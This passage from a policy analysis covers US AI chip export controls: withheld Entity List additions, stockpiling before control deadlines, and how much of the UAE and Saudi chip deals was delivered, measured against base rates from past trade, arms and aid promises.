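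The AI Diffusion Rule had a simpler history, in which one administration issued it and another declined to enforce it. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the rule would have stymied the global AI ecosystem, according to AsiaOne. This is an argument about harm to American business, which the Biden administration had weighed before issuing the rule anyway. Models of sanctions usually treat the sender as a single player with settled preferences, so those models cannot explain a gap between announcement and enforcement that came from an election.

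### The companies kept off the Entity List

The reasons for leaving a control unused seldom become public. An exception came in June 2026, when Reuters reported that the US government had held off adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) explains that an interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing.

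The panel consists of officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report. They approved the names in 2025, and the Commerce Department then had to publish them. StratNews Global, which also draws on Reuters, reports that at least 75 of the companies make advanced chips or chipmaking equipment or develop AI, and that Kessler has been reluctant to list Chinese firms since late 2025.

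A lack of agency capacity cannot explain this delay, since officials had already done most of the work and publishing a list of names takes few people. That leaves a decision by the department's leaders or the White House. The motive comes from unnamed sources, but the public record supports their account of the delay, because BIS had added no Chinese company to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, called this the longest gap in more than a decade.

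Leaving the companies off the list had drawbacks. Malay Mail (2026) reports a source's claim that some of them had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. But listing DeepSeek would have done little to restrict its access to the most advanced AI chips, because companies headquartered in China need a license for those chips anyway. The list matters more for companies such as CXMT, which buy equipment and software that other rules may not cover.

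Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded to the delay by urging the US to stop politicizing trade. But *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that commentators saw it as a positive signal for US-China relations. BIS did not answer Reuters' questions directly, saying only that it routinely uses the Entity List and many other tools against bad actors.

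### Did controls become a bargaining chip?

At the House hearing on 14 July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, accused President Trump of turning export controls "into a bargaining chip" in negotiations with China. He cited the approval of licenses for advanced AI chips and the lack of new Chinese names on the Entity List. Kessler defended the department and said it was important to enforce the list as it stood.

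Some evidence supports Kessler's answer. BIS granted listed companies far fewer new licenses than it had under the Biden administration, so companies already on the list found it much harder to buy American goods.

A list that never grows becomes easier to avoid through new subsidiaries. With the Affiliates Rule suspended and no new names added, BIS was strictly enforcing controls on companies that mattered less each month. Even an official who wanted only to enforce the existing list well would have had good reason to keep the Affiliates Rule, because it made the list harder to avoid.

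Meeks's charge is strongest for that rule, since China and the United States extended their suspensions for the same two months. It is also strong for the withheld additions, if Reuters' sources described the motive correctly. It is weaker for the H200. BIS defended those sales as good for the American technology industry, and no Chinese concession in return is publicly known. The Chinese government then restricted the imports, which it would be unlikely to do if it had bargained for them.

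### Denial is a different goal

Early and Cilizoglu define sanctions as policies that either compel targets to change their behavior or limit what they can do. Most of the research above concerns sanctions meant to change behavior, where success means that the target gives in to a demand. Chip controls are mainly meant to limit what China can do. The US government wants Chinese companies and the Chinese military to have less computing power whatever China does, and it does not offer to sell Blackwell chips in exchange for a change in Chinese policy.

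This difference makes one of Bapat and Kwon's results a weaker guide to chip controls. They found that governments tend to impose sanctions when success is unlikely, and the natural explanation is that targets that are willing to concede do so before sanctions are imposed. A denial control makes no demand, so China cannot end it by conceding. The US government's decision to impose chip controls is therefore not evidence that they were likely to fail.

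Partial enforcement also looks better when the goal is denial than when it is a concession. In the invented example, a government whose firm had 90 percent of the market would not enforce its ban fully, because the firm would lose $90 billion. If it enforced half of the ban, the target would go without $22.5 billion worth, almost as much as under full enforcement at a 50 percent share. A government seeking denial would get about half of what it wanted, while one seeking a concession might get nothing, because the target could decide to wait. Such a policy can produce a result like China's roughly 8 percent share of the world's computing power, smuggled chips included.

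A control meant to deny China chips can also become less effective even when it is fully enforced. A concession is usually a single event, but a chip shortage lasts only as long as China lacks substitutes. A control that works in 2025 may do little by 2030 if Huawei has caught up. Judging a denial control means estimating what China would have had without it, which is harder than checking whether a government met a demand.

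The two purposes, denial and bargaining, conflict once a government starts to trade a control away. Suspending the Affiliates Rule failed as denial, because subsidiaries of listed companies could buy freely again, but it helped in bargaining, because China suspended some of its own restrictions in return. That gain was smaller than it looked, because China had introduced its rare earth limits partly in response to the rule.

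Trading controls away also affects later ones. Drezner found that targets hold out when they expect senders to change their minds. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the Chinese government saw the United States reverse its block on the H20, suspend the Affiliates Rule and open the way for the H200. It now has reason to expect that it can bargain for the removal of a new control, and to prepare retaliation as soon as one is announced.

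## Can an announcement change shipments without being carried out?

An announced control can change shipments before it takes effect, and even if it never does. A government that fears the control may make concessions, so the control is never imposed. Companies may buy early, change suppliers or rearrange production. Early buying misleads analysts most, because it raises shipments at first and then makes them fall further than the control alone would.

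### Threats that work

Researchers call the period between the threat of a sanction and its imposition the threat stage. Targets willing to concede tend to do so during this stage, so the sanctions that governments impose fall mostly on targets that were never likely to yield. A study that counts only imposed sanctions therefore misses many of the successes because of selection bias.

A threat has to be believable, which is a problem when carrying it out would also hurt the sender. In *Sanctions*, Eaton and Engers (1990) modeled two governments that take turns, with the target choosing how much to concede and the sender choosing whether to sanction. The threat alone can be enough if the sanction ends once the target complies, and how much the target concedes then depends on each side's losses and patience. If the sanction continues even after the target complies, the sender gets nothing unless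 it actually imposes sanctions from time to time. In the published version, Eaton and Engers (1992) add that a milder sanction can sometimes achieve more than a harsher one.

By this reasoning, the Affiliates Rule can serve as a threat, but the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China cannot, because no Chinese concession would end it.

Clifton Morgan and Anne Miers added uncertainty in an unpublished 1999 model, which *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) explains and tests. In the model, the sender does not know whether the target is weak and would concede once sanctioned, or is tough and would hold out. Weak targets therefore sometimes bluff by acting tough, and the sender sometimes imposes sanctions to discourage bluffing.

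Suppose that a sender threatens 100 targets, of which 60 are weak. A concession is worth 50 to the sender, sanctions that fail cost it 20, and brief sanctions that succeed cost it 10, for a net gain of 40. In the model, weak targets bluff just often enough to leave the sender undecided about imposing sanctions:

chance that a weak target bluffs = (20 × 0.4) ÷ (40 × 0.6) = 1/3

If the disputed issue is worth 20 to a weak target, and brief sanctions would also cost it 20, the sender imposes sanctions half the time when a target holds out:

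chance of sanctions = 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 1/2

| Outcome | Weak targets | Tough targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gives way to the threat | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Target holds out and the sender drops the matter | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and the target gives way | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sender imposes sanctions and the target holds out | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A researcher who studied only the 30 imposed sanctions would find that 10 succeeded, or 33 percent, but the policy of threatening sanctions worked in 50 of 100 cases.

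### What the databases show

The updated TIES data set contains 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. In 567 of them, or 40 percent, the sender never imposed any. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report that targets change their policies in over half of cases when researchers count threats, compared with about a quarter in an older data set of imposed sanctions.

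The higher figure depends on a generous definition of success. In the updated TIES data, the target conceded fully or partly in 384 cases, or 27 percent of the total. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises this to 576, or 41 percent. The rate reaches 56 percent only if researchers also leave out cases with no known outcome. But threats matter under the broader definition, since 262 of the 576 successes came before any sanction was imposed.

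Morgan and Kobayashi tested the model on 625 threats for which they had enough data. Targets conceded in 134 cases. Senders imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining 491, and 93 of those targets then conceded. Senders therefore carried out 46 percent of the threats.

The model's detailed predictions fit the data poorly. It predicts that senders will be less likely to carry out a threat that would hurt the target more, because a target that resists such a threat is probably tough, but senders were more likely to do so. Threats also worked less often when the dispute concerned the sender's security, though the model predicts the opposite. Threats often succeed, but these results give little reason to think that governments judge each other the way the model assumes.

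Morgan and Kobayashi suggest that the model leaves out companies. A government restricts trade by making laws for firms. Firms may evade these laws; otherwise, they find new suppliers and customers. The harm is then closer to a one-time adjustment cost than to a loss that continues until the sanction ends. A firm that has adjusted has little reason to go back when the sanction is lifted. They did not test this idea, but it is consistent with sales of the H20, which barely sold after the US government allowed it again.

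The 46 percent figure is not a base rate for chip controls, because TIES leaves out restrictions that come without a demand and so would exclude most controls meant simply to deny China computing power. The draft US rule on Malaysia and Thailand is a better candidate for a successful threat, because Malaysia introduced its export permits within two weeks of the press reports about the draft. Malaysian officials may have already planned the permits, and the US government never said publicly that permits would be enough. Still, the order of events suggests that a control can have some effect while it is only a draft.

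### Buying before the deadline

Companies can prepare for a sanction before it is imposed. Afesorgbor (2019), in *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade*, studied sanctions from 1960 to 2009 with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as their size and distance. Imposed sanctions reduced trade between the sanctioning country and its target, while threatened ones increased it. Afesorgbor thinks companies on both sides may have stockpiled.

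The H20 appears to have followed this pattern. In late January 2025, the press reported that US officials were considering new limits on the chip. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth between January and March, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) in February estimated that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024, for around $12 billion. At that rate, Chinese companies ordered about 16 months' worth in three months.

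They received much less. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion between 27 January and 9 April, when the license requirement began. That is 29 percent of the reported orders, but the rate of sales was about twice the 2024 average. In its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia complained that it had no grace period to sell its existing stock. The lack of notice was probably deliberate, since a grace period would have let buyers receive the chips that the control was meant to stop.

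Similar rushes occurred for two other goods, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Chinese chipmakers depended on foreign suppliers for it. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM from Samsung, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December.

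The other case is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. The Dutch government published a new license requirement on 30 June 2023. It took effect in September, but ASML could use licenses it already had until the end of the year. According to ASML's quarterly results, China's share of its machine sales was 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023, 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third.

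China's share was still 49 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2024, which suggests that fear of the deadline was not the only cause of the increase. ASML said it was filling Chinese orders that it had earlier lacked the capacity to fill, many from 2022, while customers elsewhere delayed theirs. Many of the machines were also older models that the new rule did not cover. Some buyers may have hurried, but a large part of the increase was ordinary demand that ASML could finally meet.

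### How early buying distorts the data

In a hypothetical example, Chinese companies buy 10,000 chips a month. In September, the US government announces that it will ban sales from 1 January. Before the ban, the companies buy all 120,000 chips they would have bought the next year, on top of their usual purchases.

| Period | Chips bought without the ban | Chips bought with the ban |
|---|---|---|
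| October to December | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| January to March | 30,000 | 0 |
| April to December | 90,000 | 0 |
| Total over 15 months | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Following year | 120,000 | 0 |

By the end of its first year, the ban has denied the companies no chips, and they even received most of their chips early. In the second year, it denies them 120,000. An analyst who compares the quarters on either side of the deadline finds a drop of 150,000 chips, five times what the companies normally buy in a quarter. Multiplying that drop by four would wrongly suggest that the ban kept 600,000 chips out of China in a year.

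Comparing the quarter after the deadline with the same quarter a year earlier gives a more reasonable drop of 30,000, but it still doesn't account for the stockpile. It is safer to add up shipments over a period that begins before the announcement and ends after the stockpile should have run out.

The H20 figures contain the same trap. Sales went from $4.6 billion in about ten weeks to nothing in the following quarter, as Fortune (2025) reported in August. Nvidia put the lost sales at $10.5 billion over the two quarters. But it based this on orders that the threat of a ban may have inflated. The loss over the six months to late July 2025 depends on what Chinese companies would have bought if nobody had expected a ban:

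| Assumed sales without the control | Six-month total | Sales lost after subtracting the $4.6 billion delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own expectations | $15.1 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Twice the average rate of 2024 | $12 billion | $7.4 billion |
| The average rate of 2024 | $6 billion | $1.4 billion |

The last row is almost certainly too low, because Chinese demand was growing. The first row is probably too high, but the sales figures alone don't show by how much.

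Stockpiling in early 2025 does not explain why H20 orders were still missing in the autumn. At the 2024 rate, Chinese companies would have bought about $2.4 billion worth of H20s in those ten weeks, so the extra $2.2 billion worth would have lasted a little over two months and run out in June.

### Changes in production

Announcements also affect how many chips companies make. Nvidia warned in April 2025 that the new license requirement could cost it up to $5.5 billion in surplus H20s and supplies. Its quarterly filing explained that the charge was $1 billion lower because it could use some of the materials elsewhere. Part of the capacity meant for China thus went into other products within weeks.

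After the administration promised licenses that July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC. At the average 2024 price, they were worth about $3.6 billion, or 60 times what Nvidia later sold under license. By late August, after a Chinese regulator had questioned the chip's security, The Information reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop work on it. For about a month, an analyst who looked only at production would have thought the concession was working.

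Nvidia now plans without counting on sales to China. In mid-2025, it expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales, about 15 percent of what it would otherwise have forecast for the quarter. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, excluding China. Licensed sales to China had been only about 2 percent of revenue the quarter before. A new US announcement about China would probably change Nvidia's production much less than one did in 2025.

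### Switching to Chinese chips

Chinese buyers can also respond by turning to domestic suppliers. Huawei, the largest, does not publish quarterly chip sales, but Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai, has to report its revenue:

| Period | Cambricon's revenue (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | 185 |
| October to December 2024 | 989 |
| January to March 2025 | 1,111 |
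| April to June 2025 | 1,769 |
| July to September 2025 | 1,727 |

Cambricon's revenue rose by 59 percent in the quarter when the US government blocked the H20, which is consistent with buyers switching because of the control. But the increase was only about 660 million yuan, or roughly $90 million, while Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in a similar period, so Cambricon could have replaced about 1 percent of the missing sales. Its revenue rose by a much larger percentage at the end of 2024, before the H20 restriction and before the press reported that officials were considering it. Earlier controls may have contributed to that rise, but the April announcement cannot have caused it.

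The prospect of a concession can have the opposite effect. Some buyers passed on the RTX 6000D because they hoped for better American chips. If that hope also led them to postpone orders from Chinese suppliers, the possibility of an American concession slowed the growth of Nvidia's competitors.

### Fear of controls, ordinary demand or industrial policy?

A skeptic can explain most of these changes without appealing to any announcement. China has subsidized its chipmakers through a national investment fund since 2014, eight years before the main US controls on AI chips, and its government has its own reasons for limiting imports. Demand for the H20 also had a commercial cause, as companies rushed to buy chips to run the R1 model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* mentions both this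 demand and the possible ban.

The timing does not show how much of the rise in H20 deliveries came from DeepSeek and how much from fear of a ban, because R1 appeared less than two weeks before the reports about H20 limits. Nvidia's other customers are a more useful comparison because they faced no similar ban. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to late April 2025 was about 36 percent above its average for the previous four quarters, while H20 deliveries before the cutoff ran at almost double their 2024 average. General growth in demand could thus account for a little over a third of the rise in H20 deliveries. The rest came from some mixture of DeepSeek and fear of a ban.

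Records of how buyers used the chips could help separate demand for running DeepSeek's models from stockpiling in that remainder. Companies that needed H20s to run the models would have installed them at once, while stockpilers would have kept some in boxes. Order dates would also help, because buyers worried about a ban should have asked for delivery as soon as possible, even if they had no data center space ready.

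The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, is a clearer test. Until BIS dropped it in May 2025, companies in most countries had a reason to buy Nvidia's data center chips before they needed licenses. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia jumped that March, during this period. If buyers were stockpiling heavily, exports should have fallen in the following months as they used up their stock. If exports stayed high, the growth was mostly ordinary demand.

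Comparing buyers can help show whether industrial policy or American export controls caused the switch to Chinese chips. State-owned telecom companies are the most exposed to government pressure, while private internet companies are more likely to choose on price and quality. If industrial policy caused the switch, the state-owned companies should have switched first, and the timing should have no particular connection to American announcements. If private companies' purchases of Chinese chips jumped just after each announcement, especially for the kinds of chips it covered, that would suggest the controls were the cause.

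Two approaching dates will provide more evidence. Unlisted subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies have a reason to order American goods before the Affiliates Rule returns on 10 January 2027, and Chinese developers may try to finish large training runs abroad before the remote-access deadline of 17 February. Activity in the final weeks before either date would be a poor measure of normal levels.

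## How often are large announced deals delivered?

Chinese import limits kept most licensed H200s out of the mainland, so the deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are better evidence of how much gets delivered when the buyer's government wants the chips. Both governments wanted as many American chips as they could get, and in May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to help. About 19 months later, public sources confirm delivery of only a small part of the promised chips and very few running data centers.

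### What the 2025 announcements promised

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. Companies usually measure such sites by the electricity they can supply to computers, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gave the planned size as 5 gigawatts (GW), starting with 1 GW. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, would lead the project with American partners.

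The number of chips in the UAE deal came from unnamed people, not an official statement. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported a draft deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42, about four times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed it, and the rest to American companies building in the country. *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld) gave the same quantities and added that the deal might run until 2030. On these terms, the UAE would receive a million chips by the end of 2026, including 200,000 for G42.

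In Saudi Arabia, companies made the promises. Nvidia announced that Humain, an AI company the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund had set up, would build data centers of up to 500 megawatts (MW) over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand advanced chips. The first 18,000 would be GB300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In November 2025, according to Middle East AI News, the two companies raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, split between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

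Most of these figures are upper limits. A company that announces "up to" 500 MW and builds 50 MW has not broken its promise, so these announcements will tend to look worse than firm commitments when analysts compare them with deliveries.

### Six months to the main licenses

Two days before the Abu Dhabi ceremony, BIS had said it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, but Gulf buyers still needed licenses under older rules. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept enforcing the license requirement for certain groups of countries, including one the UAE belonged to because of concerns about missile technology.

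TechInformed reported that in October 2025 BIS issued licenses for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, after the Emirati government committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. A chip in a Blackwell rack costs up to about $49,000, so each billion dollars buys at least 20,000 chips. These licenses probably covered less than a quarter of the 500,000 chips in the draft deal for 2025.

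The U.S. Department of Commerce did not approve the sales to G42 and Humain until 19 November, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not list. This was about a third of what the draft deal had set aside for G42 in a single year and 6 percent of Humain's 600,000, although chips for Humain's American sites would not need an export license.

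Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to several parts of the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before it authorized sales. The State Department hinted that it still had doubts about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the country's relationship with China.

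### What had arrived by late 2026

Humain had received its first Nvidia shipment by 30 December 2025, six weeks after the approval (Ismail, 2025, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*). The UAE first confirmed a delivery on 8 May 2026, almost a year after the ceremony, when its ambassador in Washington announced that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived. *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (The National, 2026) quotes the ambassador saying more were on the way, but gives no quantity. By July, G42 had received only that first batch.

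The clearest number for the UAE is for a different company, Aleria. In August, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reported the deployment. That is 1.6 percent of the million chips in the draft deal, and some of the 16,000 may be outside the UAE, because the same expansion includes a data center in the United States. American companies were to receive four-fifths of the million, and the US government has not published how many chips they have shipped.

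Data-center capacity is easier to track. The partners in the Abu Dhabi campus said its first 200 MW would start running in 2026. Construction of the two buildings has finished and the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test power and cooling, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings could hold 70,000 to 100,000 chips. The lower figure is based on Just Security's estimate that a 100 MW site holds 35,000 Blackwell chips. The higher figure comes from the analyst firm TrendForce, cited in The Times of Israel, which counted only the power that the servers draw.

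Humain is further behind. In August 2025 its chief executive expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW each, as Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025) reported. When Humain launched its Nvidia cloud service a year later, it provided 1.1 MW, according to Ismail (2026). Humain's next order is for about 6,000 chips of the same generation that need 14 MW, which gives a rough count for the cloud:

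6,000 × (1.1 ÷ 14) ≈ 470 chips

Humain also runs chips from AMD, which began serving customers in August. AMD (2026) did not disclose how many.

| Promise | Due by the end of 2026 | Confirmed by early December 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's chips, from the reported draft | 200,000 | 35,000 licensed in November 2025; a first batch of unknown size delivered by May 2026 | At most 18 percent delivered by July 2026 |
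| Abu Dhabi campus | 200 MW running | Buildings for 200 MW finished, not yet running | All built, none running |
| Humain's chips | 200,000, a third of the three-year plan | 35,000 licensed; a first shipment of unknown size | 18 percent licensed |
| Humain's first two sites | Up to 200 MW running | 1.1 MW of Nvidia chips, plus the AMD systems | Less than 1 percent without the AMD systems |

Humain hopes to reach about 35 MW by mid-2027. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes what appears to be the plan for getting there. The 14 MW order comes first and is due to begin in late 2026. Another 70 MW of newer chips would follow in 2027, with 50 MW for an unnamed American customer and 20 MW for Humain's own cloud. The present 1.1 MW, the 14 MW and the 20 MW total about 35 MW, so adding the new announcement to the mid-2027 target would probably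 count some capacity twice. Even if all 84 MW opens on time, Humain will have about a sixth of the 500 MW after two of the five years.

### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the license requirement for advanced chip exports to some buyers in the UAE: Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The approval excludes other state-owned companies and government contractors. Anyone else in the UAE must still apply for a license, though BIS promised to look favorably on applications that involve the Emirati investment company MGX.

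Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. Just Security described nearly unrestricted access for the government and G42, while Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stressed that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the country. Morgan Lewis is right about the text, but the draft deal reserved all the chips for G42 and American companies, and the list covers the most likely recipients among them. The practical effect on the deal is therefore close to what Just Security described.

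G42's access expires on 6 April 2027 unless G42 and Core42 "become US companies" or BIS approves them again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define a US company.

Just Security also warned that the change lifted limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers, because BIS had imposed those limits through licenses. The remote-access rule of November 2026 closed part of that gap, since it applies to data centers anywhere. But the July rule also made deliveries harder to track, because a license-free shipment leaves no license record for Congress to release, and the export filings companies must still make are confidential.

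### Where chips wait when the buyer is willing

China blocked H200s at the import step. That step caused no trouble in the Gulf, where the delay came from steps before and after it.

- **Licensing.** Six months passed between the announcements and the approvals for G42 and Humain, partly because the US government wanted investment and security terms settled first. The H200 had its legal text 38 days after President Trump's statement and its first license about a month after that.
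- **Construction.** Just Security's contributors estimate that before the war with Iran, it took about 22 months on average to connect a 100 MW data center in the UAE. Counting from May 2025, the first 100 MW would have been due around March 2027 even if every license had been instant. Humain's plan to open two such sites within a year of breaking ground was therefore optimistic from the start.
- **War.** After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in the Gulf. Amazon's servers in the UAE and Bahrain had been offline since early March when Just Security published its analysis in July. It calculates that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher building costs and a modest insurance premium would make an Emirati data center less profitable than an American one.
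- **Power and money.** On 8 November 2026 Humain signed loans worth up to $667 million with a Saudi state fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million will buy chips for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million will pay for grid connections for as much as 1 GW.

Nexithon Technologies infers from the loans that power connections, not chips, will become scarce. The loans are weak evidence for that, because a grid connection costs far less per megawatt than the chips it powers and has to be built first. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) provides better evidence. It reported that in October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100 MW data center in Riyadh, and chips delivered for that site could not be used until it was built.

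The buildings in the UAE seem to be ahead of the average schedule despite the war. If the campus starts running in early 2027, most of what looks like a failure to deliver will have been a delay.

### Four kinds of promise that researchers have counted

The Gulf deals are too recent to have a final delivery rate, but older promises can supply a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases.

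**Trade purchases.** In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years, on top of 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown gives the final count, based on US trade statistics, in *China bought none of the extra $200 billion of US exports in Trump's trade deal* (2022). China had promised to buy $502.4 billion in total, including the 2017 baseline, and bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent. That was less than the baseline alone, so none of the extra purchases happened. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, especially in services such as travel.

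**Arms sales.** In May 2017 the White House announced arms sales to Saudi Arabia worth nearly $110 billion. Within weeks, Bruce Riedel of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wrote that there were letters of interest or intent but no contracts. By October 2018, according to the Pentagon, Saudi Arabia had signed for $14.5 billion, or 13 percent of the announced total. The next month it signed for a missile-defense system worth about $15 billion, which doubled the share to about 27 percent. Most of the weapons were still years from arriving.

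**Foreign aid.** Matt Waldman's *Falling Short* (2008), written for a group of aid agencies in Afghanistan, found that donors had committed $25 billion since 2001 and spent $15 billion. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, used a stricter test in *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011). It measured how much of the aid donors scheduled for a given year appeared in the recipient government's accounts that year. Across 32 countries, the share was 43 percent in 2010, almost the same as in 2005. Some of the rest arrived late or outside the government's accounts. Aleš Bulíř and Javier Hamann, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in 2001 that donors' commitments were of little or no use for predicting what they would pay.

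**Election pledges.** *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Robert Thomson and colleagues, 2017) examines more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Governing parties in many countries kept most of their pledges at least partly, and British governments kept more than four-fifths. Coalition governments generally kept a smaller share.

| Promise | Share delivered | Period allowed | Measure of delivery |
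|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese purchases under Phase One | 57 percent of the total, none of the extra $200 billion | 2 years | US export statistics |
| Saudi arms package | 13 percent after 17 months, about 27 percent after 18 | No clear deadline | Signed contracts |
| Aid to Afghanistan | 60 percent | About 6 years | Money that donors had spent |
| Scheduled aid to 32 countries | 43 percent | 1 year | Money in the recipient government's accounts |
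| Governing parties' election pledges | Roughly half to more than four-fifths, depending on the country | One term of office | Pledges at least partly kept, each counting once |

### Which comparison fits chip concessions?

The Saudi arms package is the closest match to the UAE chip deal. Both deals accompanied a visit by President Trump to the Gulf, and both required the US government to approve the sales and private companies to then agree on contracts and make the goods. However, the White House announced the $110 billion figure for the arms package, while the number of chips for the UAE came from unnamed people describing a draft. G42's licenses covered 18 percent of its reported allowance for 2025 and 2026, which falls between the arms package's 13 and 27 percent. This is only one comparison, and licenses and signed contracts both come well before delivery.

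The estimate depends heavily on which comparison the analyst uses. The draft deal would have sent a million chips to the UAE by the end of 2026. At the arms package's delivery rate, 130,000 to 270,000 of them would arrive. At the rates for aid, 430,000 to 600,000 would. For Phase One, Bown's 57 percent gives 570,000, but counting only the extra purchases gives none. Counting only the extra purchases is better here, because China already bought a great deal from the United States in 2017, whereas the UAE had few advanced chips and nearly all of the promised million would be new.

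Chip deals may do better than the arms package because factories make chips much faster than warships, and Gulf companies want to earn money from the chips as soon as possible. The arms deal is also well known largely because it fell so far short, and analysts who pick comparisons from memory will choose too many famous failures. Bown's count is less open to this objection because he began tracking the purchases while the agreement was still running. The aid surveys are the least likely to reflect one unusual case because they cover many countries, but giving money away differs from selling a scarce product that other customers are waiting to buy.

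Election pledges have a high success rate, which is a reasonable guide to whether BIS will eventually publish a rule it has promised but a poor guide to how many chips will arrive under that rule. Most pledges concern things that a government can do by passing a law or changing a budget, and the success rate counts small and large pledges equally.

### Do governments keep promises better when they can act alone?

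A promise that needs nobody else's agreement should be easier to keep. The pledge study supports this, since parties that governed alone generally kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. The Gulf cases also fit this pattern. BIS could issue the July 2026 rule alone, and it took effect the day it was released. The chips and data centers depended on many other people and came slowly.

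Government control over buyers does less to explain the results of Phase One. China's large energy importers are state-owned, so its government had more control over energy purchases than over most others. Yet China met only 37 percent of its energy target, the lowest share of any category, compared with 83 percent for farm goods. The energy target was several times what China had bought in 2017, which suggests that the size of a promise can matter more than control over the buyers.

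US chip restrictions are also a poor fit. The US government could impose them without anyone's consent, but none of the four prominent ones of 2025 both took effect promptly and lasted in its original form. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, suspended the Affiliates Rule within weeks and took more than a year to issue its limits on chips for Southeast Asia, while the administration relented on the H20 after three months. Four cases are too few for a rate, and the press pays more attention to abandoned rules than to those that stay in force, such as the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. But these cases show that a government can change its mind even about rules it controls alone, and that other governments can give it reasons to, as China did with the Affiliates Rule.

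## How should forecasters and analysts weigh announcements against delivery data?

Past deals give a rough idea of how much gets delivered, but they are too few and too varied to settle a forecast for a single policy. A better approach starts with the maximum number of chips the policy allows, estimates how many will get through each step, and revises the estimate as evidence arrives. Several people published H200 forecasts in advance, and comparing their figures with the results shows where forecasts tend to go wrong.

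### How earlier forecasts turned out

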